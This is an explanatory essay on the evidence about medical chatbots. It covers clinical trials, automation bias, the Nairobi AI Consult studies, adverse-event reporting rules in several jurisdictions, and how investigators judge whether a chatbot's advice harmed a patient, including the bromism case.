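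A newer study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), tested a chatbot that guides the user. Google offered 5,960 US adults a place in the trial inside its Health App. Two groups used versions of an agent that took them through preparing for a doctor's appointment, and the third used a chatbot with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better matched to the patient, with similarly high safety in all groups. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. This is a real benefit, and preparing for an appointment is a sensible use of a chatbot because a doctor sees the patient next. But every group used AI, and the survey came straight after the conversation, so the study does not show whether the appointments went any better.

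### Doctors with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the first well-known trial with doctors, tested whether access to GPT-4 improved their reasoning about written cases. The results were disappointing. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

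Later trials found clear benefits. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases but gave doctors a customized GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the doctor's and criticized both. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with doctors who had taken a course on using AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with students. The table lists these trials with the Oxford trial. The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

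| Study | Users | Measure | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 British adults | Named a relevant condition | Under half | Under 34.5% | 94.9% |
| Goh and colleagues | 50 doctors | Reasoning score (median) | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 US doctors | Reasoning score | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 58 doctors in Pakistan | Reasoning score | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above doctors with it |
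| *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* | 68 students | Correct top diagnosis | 32.4% | 77.5% | Not given |

Everett and colleagues credit their gain to the tool's design, since the model alone scored about the same as in 2024. That is plausible, but the share of doctors who had never used generative AI also fell, from 32% in the earlier trial to 8% in the later one. The 75% also comes from the first answers of doctors who then consulted the AI and could revise them. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of these doctors' improvement may be due simply to reconsidering their answers.

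The gains were largest where people knew least. On one rheumatology case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with a model chose the right diagnosis, and none of those without one did. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. A chatbot may therefore be more useful to a junior doctor than to the specialist who tests it for the hospital.

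There is little sign that chatbots save time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies and found no overall difference in time taken. They also found that AI improved the quality of clinical documents, while factual error rates stayed at roughly 26% to 36%. In a second trial by Goh's team (summarized in *AI Consilium*, 2026), doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. The extra time may be justified, because checking an answer properly takes time.

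### When the chatbot is deliberately wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the most direct test of whether doctors catch a chatbot's mistakes. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half the doctors received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

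Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9%, and those given suggestions with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, the drop on those cases averaged about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read a wrong answer was probably larger still, because these averages include doctors who never looked at the suggestions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% consulted the chatbot.

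The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Doctors whose chatbot was wrong half the time scored 73.3%, while doctors without a model in the other Pakistani trial scored 42.6%. This comparison is weak evidence because the trials tested different doctors and perhaps different cases, but it is a reason not to treat the 14-point difference as proof that doctors should avoid chatbots.

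Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment did not involve a chatbot, and each suggestion was a single category with no supporting argument. A chatbot's fluent reasoning might make the problem worse, although nobody seems to have tested that directly.

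Explanations, an obvious remedy, have had poor results. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In the study of rare blood diseases, biased output greatly reduced the benefit to doctors, and having the model reason longer did not fix this.

Doctors' answers can also influence the chatbot's. In a sample of cases from Everett and colleagues, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, but 48% of the time when it had seen the doctor's answers. The researchers had told the AI to work independently. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" is therefore getting a much less independent second opinion than she thinks.

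### Real patients in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o at set points in the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer may open, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. An earlier version worked only when staff clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

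Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Officers also seemed to learn from the tool, because the share of visits that first triggered a red signal fell from 45% to 35%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

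Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, and most of the others worked for Penda. The graders saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was.

The randomized follow-up had no authors from OpenAI, although three worked for Penda. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They randomized officers instead of patients because officers who learned from the tool would carry that knowledge over to patients they treated without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and unresolved symptoms.

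Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher in the AI group. The 23% is the reduction in the odds of failure after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, and plausible values range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial rules out a large effect on patients in either direction, but not a small one. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

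The notes were better again. Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost. One officer, Vyonne Njeri, told Michigan Public that a yellow signal had prompted her to listen to the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. However, the officers did not prescribe antibiotics for fever more appropriately or diagnose more cases of high blood pressure.

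Reviewers attributed none of the six deaths or 27 hospitalizations to the tool. The trial was too small to detect rare harms, and it excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, so it is weak evidence about the errors that worry safety bodies most.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. At least 634 of those involved good advice, because only 82 alerts were not rated safe and appropriate. Failing to act fully on good advice was therefore much more common in these clinics than following bad advice.

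### Why the results differ

Chatbots probably helped doctors but not the public because the doctors gave them more complete information. Everett and colleagues showed doctors how to paste the entire case into the tool, while the Oxford participants mostly described it in their own words, as patients do, and left things out. Doctors are also better at choosing from a list of possible diagnoses. The age of the models doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4o failed to help the Oxford participants, while an older model, in a better interface, helped the American doctors.

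Differences in training and starting level probably explain much of the variation among doctors. A group that scores 42.6% unaided has far more room to improve than one that scores 75%. Training seems to help people use a chatbot, but the 20-hour course did not stop doctors from accepting its mistakes. In the Nairobi studies, the result depends mostly on the outcome measured. The tool clearly improved the records, but any effect on patients was too small for the trial to detect.

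The Oxford, Nairobi and automation bias trials all used GPT-4o, and even the trials published in 2026 mostly collected their data in 2024 and 2025, so none of these results describe the models of December 2026. Newer models make fewer errors, so the benefits to doctors are probably larger now, but the human weaknesses are less likely to have changed.

### How far to rely on a human check

A human check is worth having, but it catches too few errors to make an unsafe chatbot safe. It can work well when the error contradicts information the user can easily see. When the tool in Everett and colleagues' trial said that a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F had a fever, one doctor noticed and corrected the error. But after doctors in the trial consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%. Patients are a weaker check, since many ask a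 chatbot because they do not know the answer.

Whether doctors benefit from trusting a chatbot depends on how often it is wrong. As a rough illustration, suppose that good advice raises a doctor's score by 10 points, as in Everett and colleagues' trial, and that a wrong answer leaves the score 28 points lower than a right one would, as the automation bias trial suggests. The average benefit then disappears when about 36% of answers are wrong. Current models are wrong much less often than that on most questions, so doctors who use them should benefit on average, but an average benefit does little to make up for a wrong answer that kills someone.

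Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues go further in an August 2026 *JAMA* article. According to epocrates' summary, they argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors who use AI, at least for five cognitive tasks, and they say this prospect is "unsettling but seems probable". The trials give them some support, since the model alone scored highest in every trial that reported its score. But in those trials, people had already gathered the facts and written them down. An autonomous chatbot would usually depend on the patient to supply the facts, and the Oxford trial shows how much can go wrong when patients have to do that.

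As models improve, people may also become worse at catching their errors. The experiments planted errors in a third to a half of the cases, so an attentive user had a fair chance of becoming suspicious. If only 3% of answers are wrong, a doctor will typically see dozens of correct answers before a wrong one. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment began following wrong suggestions after only ten correct ones. No trial has yet tested how often people catch errors this rare.

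## Collecting reports of chatbot errors

Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to wrong advice, but not which wrong advice chatbots give in ordinary care. Safety bodies depend on people to notice those errors and report them. Device law requires some reports, but nearly all reporting on general-purpose chatbots is voluntary.

### Who must report under US device law

The American duties are in Part 803 of the federal device regulations, which FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* summarizes.

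| Who reports | What triggers the report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or it malfunctioned and would be likely to do so if the malfunction recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Maker | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or one that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
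| Importer | A death or serious injury | FDA and the maker | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | A malfunction of the kind that makers must report | The maker | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or similar facility | A death | FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | A serious injury | The maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Summary of the year's death and injury reports | FDA | January 1 |

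The reporting deadline runs from the day the reporter becomes aware of the event. A hospital becomes aware when its medical personnel learn of the event, and a manufacturer usually does when any employee learns of it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a serious injury as one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

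The reporting requirement applies when a device may have been a factor, even without proof that it was the cause. The regulation lists user error among the ways a device can contribute, along with poor design and labeling. If a chatbot were a device, its maker could not withhold a report on the grounds that the nurse should have checked the answer.

The reporting rules have gaps even for devices. Doctors' offices have no duty to report, and hospitals may report malfunctions that hurt nobody but do not have to. A near miss therefore has to be reported to the FDA only if the maker hears about it and a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

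### One burn, two products

Suppose a nurse asks a general-purpose chatbot where to put the return electrode and follows its advice to place it over the patient's shoulder blade. The patient wakes with a burn that needs a skin graft, so the burn probably counts as a serious injury.

The hospital has to report the burn because the pad is a medical device and the reporting rules cover user error. It has ten working days to tell the pad's maker, which then has 30 days to tell the FDA. Nobody has to tell the chatbot's maker. The FDA's records will list a burn from an electrode pad, and they will include the chatbot only if the nurse mentioned it and someone put it in the description.

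If the chatbot were also a device, the hospital would have to notify its maker too, and the maker would have to assess the complaint and report the injury to the FDA. If a colleague had moved the pad in time, the hospital would have no duty to report, but a maker that heard about the chatbot's answer might still have to report it as a malfunction.

Even the word "malfunction" is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. The regulation defines it as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the intended performance depends on the use for which the company labels or markets the product. A company that has never offered its chatbot for positioning electrodes has set no specification for that use that the chatbot could fail to meet. The definition also excludes some health-branded chatbots, since software that meets all four conditions of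 the decision support exemption is not a device either.

A chatbot error at home is even less likely to be reported. If a man injects too much insulin on a chatbot's advice, there is no defect in the insulin to report, and his home is not a facility required to report errors. The emergency doctor who treats him will probably record a dosing mistake and may never ask where he got the dose.

### Britain, the European Union and Australia

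In Britain, anyone can report a suspected problem with a medicine or medical device through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Reporting is voluntary for the public, but device makers have legal deadlines, which Britain tightened in June 2025. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died or suffered an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health.

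A patient can submit a Yellow Card report about ChatGPT, but the MHRA has said that such products are unlikely to be medical devices, so the report would not oblige OpenAI to investigate. The Learn from Patient Safety Events service is a better option for NHS staff in England because it records what went wrong in a patient's care, whatever product was involved.

In the European Union, device makers have the same 15-, 10- and 2-day reporting limits. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. This rule would suit chatbots well, because many chatbot faults show up only across a large number of answers. EU countries differ on whether hospitals and doctors must report. Australia's rules also cover only devices. A sponsor has 10 days to report a death or serious injury and 30 days to report an event that could cause one if it happened again.

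These systems are hard to search for reports involving AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes an attempt to collect reports from several regulators. The standard device names had no codes for AI, so the researchers had to screen many records by hand, and automated text analysis wasn't accurate enough to replace this screening. The EU's central module for incident reports was not yet in operation.

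The EU's AI Act is the only law among these that clearly covers general-purpose chatbots. The makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, including those in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to health. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that allows 10 days for a first report of a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. The Commission has been able to enforce the reporting duty since August 2026.

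This duty covers only harm, so a dangerous answer that a nurse catches in time does not have to be reported. It also covers only incidents the company finds out about, and hospitals have no general duty to tell the company about them. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems such as emergency triage tools, but leaves health incidents involving medical devices to device law.

### What the FDA's reports reveal about AI devices

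The FDA has long published device reports in its MAUDE database (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). MAUDE covers only products that the FDA treats as devices. Studies of it therefore reveal little about ChatGPT, but they do show how well mandatory reporting works for the AI products it covers.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a glucose meter with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, so the higher counts don't show that these products are the most dangerous.

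Babic and colleagues counted how often reports lacked basic facts, but did not give an overall figure for the share with too little detail to interpret.

| Missing fact | Reports on AI devices | Device reports overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

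The 73% may be a mistake, because the same paper's counts (610 of 943) come to 65%. Either way, AI reports were less complete than device reports in general. Makers sometimes tried to get the missing information and failed. In one report, the glucose meter's maker wrote that the user had refused to help with troubleshooting.

The labels were also unreliable. Makers classified 91% of the reports as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. In both death reports, the family had called to say that a user of the glucose meter had died, but nothing in either report connected the death to the meter. In another case, a test of blood flow to the heart missed a patient's disease. The maker reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

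In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to relabel the reports from their descriptions. By then there were 1,852 reports on AI devices, of which 1,841 had usable text. The model's label for the type of event differed from the maker's in 119 of them. In a sample of disagreements without ties, human judges preferred the model's label 88% of the time. They agreed unanimously that three reports labelled as deaths described malfunctions, and that one labelled as an injury described a death. In that case, a stroke patient vomited and stopped breathing inside an MRI scanner, where the staff could not see her distress.

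Reports about AI devices often don't concern the AI itself. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports on AI products between 2021 and October 2025, a tally repeated in iTiger's *AI Integration in Hospitals Brings Risks of Surgical Errors and Misidentified Organs*. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned a problem with software, an algorithm or programming. According to one of these reports, a prenatal ultrasound program attached the wrong labels to parts of a fetus. The report described no injury, and the maker said that it did not indicate a safety problem.

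According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, only 5.2% of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by July 2023 had any reported adverse event. This could mean that the devices are safe, that few people use them or that nobody recognizes their errors, and the database doesn't show which.

Even complete reports would miss some of the problems that matter for AI. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. The program may have been right even if the patient turns out to be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but no single case shows that. A chatbot that sends slightly too many people home would be similarly hard to detect from individual cases.

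The FDA is replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it launched on March 11, 2026 for drugs, vaccines and cosmetics. The FDA planned to move device reports to the new system in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) predicts faster publication and built-in charts, and notes that the duty to report has not changed. The charts will make reports easier to count, but will also make readers more likely to mistake the counts for a measure of risk.

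### Voluntary routes

Patients, caregivers and health professionals can report problems to the FDA through its MedWatch program, online or on a paper form. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, these include serious adverse events, use errors and product quality problems. Hospitals can also use MedWatch for malfunctions they are not required to report. If a general-purpose chatbot is not a device, a MedWatch report would not trigger device duties for its company, but it could be useful evidence that people use the chatbot for medical care, which bears on its intended use.

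A hospital can more safely be candid with a patient safety organization because the 2005 law protects the material it prepares for the organization, such as a nurse's account of why she trusted the chatbot. The law doesn't protect the patient's medical record or excuse the hospital from mandatory reporting.

This protection can make it harder to warn the chatbot's maker. Federal rules let a hospital share protected material about an FDA-regulated product with the FDA or with a company that must report to the FDA, but this permission does not seem to cover products the FDA does not regulate. A hospital that wants to alert OpenAI would do better to write a separate account from unprotected records, without patient details.

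Many states also require hospitals to report serious events. Minnesota, for example, uses a national list that includes serious injury from a burn during care, so the electrode burn would qualify there. Pennsylvania also requires reports of near misses. These systems cover an event whether or not a device was involved, but they classify it mainly by what happened to the patient. The event would be recorded as a burn, and the chatbot would again appear only if the reporter mentioned it in the description. California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, but its definition concerns catastrophic risks and loss of control, so an ordinary wrong answer about an electrode would not qualify.

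Public databases of AI incidents instead select cases by whether AI was involved. The nonprofit-run AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and draws heavily on news stories. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that searches the news automatically. Both cover chatbots whatever their legal status. But deaths and lawsuits make the news far more often than near misses, so these databases are better for finding cases to investigate than for learning what usually goes wrong.

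### ECRI's network and its survey

ECRI's free Problem Reporting Network has taken confidential reports of device and technology problems since 1972. Clinical and engineering experts triage and investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report with recommendations and informs manufacturers, care providers and regulators. ECRI also draws on the reports when choosing the hazards for its annual list.

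On August 25, 2026, ECRI added a way to report AI errors, wrong outputs and unsafe behavior, including errors caught before they reached a patient. It covers operational as well as clinical use, so a hospital buyer could report a chatbot that recommended substandard gloves. The reporting network is separate from ECRI's patient safety organization, which has gathered more than 8 million reports of safety events.

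The network is probably the best way for American hospitals to report errors by a chatbot that is not a device. It works regardless of the product's legal status, has engineers who can repeat the question, and can publish a warning. But ECRI addressed its appeal to care providers and clinicians, which leaves out most of the people who ask chatbots about their health at home.

Schabacker said in November that AI reports had begun to arrive, but Health Data Management's coverage gives no number and does not specify whether any concerned a chatbot. Schabacker also said that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help with its FDA contract on AI devices. That project aims to measure how devices perform over time in clinical use, which could reveal gradual changes that no individual would think to report.

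ECRI announced the new route with a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

Nine percent of 124 is about 11 people. If the 124 were a random sample of such leaders, the true share could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. The real uncertainty is larger, because ECRI did not explain in its announcement how it recruited them, and people who have seen an AI error may be more willing to answer a survey about AI.

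The figure measures the share of respondents who knew of an error that got through, not the number of errors per use. A leader whose hospital had one such error in a million uses counts the same as a leader whose clinic had twenty in a thousand. Two respondents from the same hospital could both have reported the same error, and the figure leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

The 9% is also not specific to chatbots, because the announcement does not say which tools made the errors. Respondents most often encountered AI scribes (37%), followed by decision support built into health records and clinical assistants or chatbots (31% each). The most useful result may be the 35% who were unsure, because a reporting system that relies on safety leaders will miss many errors if they cannot tell whether they have seen a wrong output.

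### What a useful report contains

An investigator needs enough detail to ask the chatbot the same question again and to work out what difference the answer made. A report containing only "the AI gave wrong advice about an electrode" is almost useless for this.

- **Product.** Name the app and the type of account. ChatGPT on a nurse's own phone and a chatbot that the hospital has licensed can have different models and hidden instructions.
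- **Version.** Copy the model name from the screen and note the date and time, since a maker may replace the model without changing the name. Record whether the chatbot could search the web, remember earlier conversations or read connected records.
- **Prompt.** Give the exact words, including earlier messages and any files. The patient may have had metal implants that ruled out the usual sites for the pad, and a paraphrase could omit them.
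- **Full answer.** Save all of it, with any warnings and citations. "It said the shoulder blade was fine" does not reveal whether the next sentence told the nurse to check the manufacturer's instructions.
- **Action taken.** Describe who read the answer, what they checked and what they did. If the nurse had already placed the pad before she asked, the chatbot can't have caused her to put it there.
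- **Outcome.** State whether the patient suffered harm, whether someone caught the error and how, or whether nothing happened. If the outcome is still unknown, say so and send an update.

Whoever reports the error should save the conversation before anyone deletes it, and remove the patient's name and other identifying details from the copy that leaves the hospital. It also helps to ask the question again in several new conversations and record those answers separately. A correct answer in a later conversation does not rule out the original error.

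Most device report forms have no field for a prompt or a model version, so reporters have to put these details in the free-text description.

### Why so few errors appear

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that they may use with patient information. In January 2026 its watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General (2026), warned that the VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

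The full review followed in June. Inspectors searched the VA's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. Yet staff were using AI tools for patient care. Of 135 prompts they had shared in one app, 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes and summarizing records.

The VA's tools very likely made some mistakes. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a fabrication rate of 1.5%. The researchers classified 44% of the fabrications as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. That study did not test the VA's tools, but even a much lower rate would produce errors across a health system as large as the VA.

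More likely, the system did not record the chatbot's role in errors. It had no category for AI, and the patient safety center's AI lead told inspectors that a manager might file a report under the patient's outcome without identifying the chatbot's role. The VA also could not tell afterwards which records a chatbot had helped to write. It plans to add an AI category and teach staff to recognize events involving AI by April 2027. The category should help, but only when the person filing the report knows that a chatbot was involved. Labeling AI-written notes would help when that person would not otherwise know.

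Several other things keep errors out of reporting systems. A fluent wrong answer may never arouse suspicion. A nurse who used a chatbot against hospital policy has a reason not to mention it. Someone who spots a bad answer will usually ignore it. Babic and colleagues similarly describe doctors who stop using an unhelpful program without telling anyone. Patients at home may not know that they can report an error.

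The number of reports is a poor measure of a product's safety because it depends not only on how often the product is wrong, but also on how many people use it and how many of its errors they notice and report. Suppose two chatbots each answer a million medical questions. The first gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time, and people report one in 1,000 of those answers, which makes 10 reports. The second is unsafe only 0.5% of the time, but its users have had training and report one in 100, so it gets 50 reports, five times as many as the less safe chatbot.

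Calculating an error rate requires the number of uses, which usually only the company that runs the chatbot knows. The VA lacked this number as well as the reports, because it could not measure how widely its staff used the tools for clinical work. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, write that reports on AI devices also lack the number of uses, and rarely separate the AI's part from that of the hardware, the workflow or the user.

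Reports are still worth collecting, because they can reveal a kind of error that no tester thought of, and one well-documented case can justify a warning. To find out how often errors happen, a hospital has to look for them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a review of 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan clinics that found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115, or 7.8%. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. A hospital that provides its own chatbot could similarly have doctors grade a random sample of conversations each month. As with test questions, finding no errors in 300 conversations would rule out an error rate above about 1%, which voluntary reports could not do, however many the hospital received.

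## Judging whether a chatbot harmed a patient

When a report describes bad advice from a chatbot and harm to a patient, the advice may not have caused the harm. The patient may have ignored the advice, or the illness may already have been too advanced for better advice to matter. To judge whether the chatbot contributed, an investigator has to reconstruct each step between the question put to the chatbot and the harm.

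### Five questions for an investigator

1. What did the chatbot say? People remember the gist of an answer and forget the warning in its last line, so the investigator needs the text itself.
2. Was the answer wrong, given what the person had told it? The fair comparison is with a competent clinician who had only the same words to go on. Most sore throats are not cancer, so "cancer is unlikely" can be a reasonable reply to someone who turns out to have it. But a clinician would also ask how long the throat had hurt and whether swallowing was difficult. A chatbot that reassures without asking has made a mistake, even if the odds favored its answer.
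3. Did the person act on the answer? Someone who had already decided to stay home may only have wanted agreement. Order receipts, canceled appointments and messages to relatives can show whether the decision came before or after the conversation.
4. What would have happened without the chatbot? The investigator has to work out what the person would have done instead, and then whether that would have changed the outcome. A day's delay can be disastrous for a stroke and make no difference to a slow-growing tumor.
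5. What else contributed? Candidates include the disease itself, other drugs, an earlier misdiagnosis, the price of a doctor's visit and a long wait in an emergency room.

Investigators of drug side effects have a similar problem. The World Health Organization's scale for suspected reactions runs from "certain" down to "unlikely", with a separate category for reports that nobody can assess. Investigators base their rating partly on whether the reaction stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient restarts it. Advice has no equivalent test because the patient can't undo having read it, so investigators can usually rate the link to harm no higher than "probable".

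The degree of certainty needed depends on the decision. An American civil court generally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. A safety body can issue a warning on weaker evidence, since a dangerous answer is a hazard even if it has not hurt anyone.

### Transcripts, memory and reruns

A chatbot's reply depends on what came earlier in the conversation, so an investigator needs all of it. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over advice about his dizzy spells. According to eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, ChatGPT initially told him to see a physician, but he alleges that it stopped doing so in later conversations. Either side could support its case by accurately quoting only some of the messages.

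A user's next message can also change how safe the advice is. Orenstein, in *ChatGPT sent me to the ER*, describes asking about symptoms an hour before dinner guests arrived. ChatGPT recommended that he get checked "soon, ideally today", and he planned to wait. It then offered to list the signs of an emergency. When he accepted, it described a possible tear in a neck artery and listed six warning signs. A user who closed the app after the first reply would have missed those signs.

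ChatGPT can also use details from earlier conversations if its memory is on. Winters says the chatbot exploited his beliefs because it knew he was a pastor. An investigator who types his questions into a new account would be testing a chatbot without this information. Custom instructions, connected medical records and web search can also change the answer.

The model may also have changed. Winters used GPT-4o in 2025, but ChatGPT was running newer models by the time he sued. Even with the same model and settings, a second run may give a different answer.

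A rerun can still help an investigator assess a patient's account. Suppose OpenAI restored the old version and replayed the conversation 100 times. If 30 replies were dangerous, the patient's account would be quite plausible. If none were, the dangerous reply would probably be rare under those settings, but the patient could still have received it. Only the company is likely to have the old version and its hidden instructions, so an outside investigator needs its cooperation, even though it may become a defendant.

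### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-known medical case report is *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him.

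The diagnosis of bromide poisoning is beyond serious doubt. Bromide builds up in the body and disturbs the nervous system. The man's bromide level was 1,700 mg per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he spent three weeks in the hospital, according to *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*.

The chatbot's part is much less clear. The doctors never saw the conversation, and they inferred from the dates that the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. The case report, as quoted in mivision's *ChatGPT Query Leads to Hospitalisation* (2025), says he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". Those words might reflect a warning from ChatGPT or the doctors' own guess about what it meant. The answer could have been correct if the man asked a general chemistry question, but it was dangerous if he asked what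 to put on his food.

When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. It noted that context mattered but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account more believable, but he may not have asked the same question as the doctors.

ChatGPT probably contributed to the poisoning. The man had already decided to avoid chloride, but sodium bromide is an odd choice, and he would have been less likely to think of it alone. A web search might have led him to the same product, and he bought it from an online seller. Without the conversation, no one can assess whether ChatGPT gave bad advice in the sense of the second question.

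The phrase "influenced by" in the report's title is a fair description. Newspapers were less careful, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticizes the *New York Post* for a headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice". Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The terms may matter in court, but they do not help establish what the chatbot told the patient.

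### Delayed care after reassurance

When a chatbot's answer delays care, the patient is already ill, so the investigator has to estimate how much the lost time mattered. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger et al., 2024) describes a patient who relied on an erroneous answer from ChatGPT when deciding what to do about symptoms of a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. The symptoms pass, but the risk of a full stroke is highest in the next few days, when treatment can reduce it. The delay therefore put the patient in danger, whether or not a stroke followed.

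The word "caused" in that title is too strong for a single case. People often ignore symptoms that go away by themselves, and this patient might have waited to seek care even without a chatbot.

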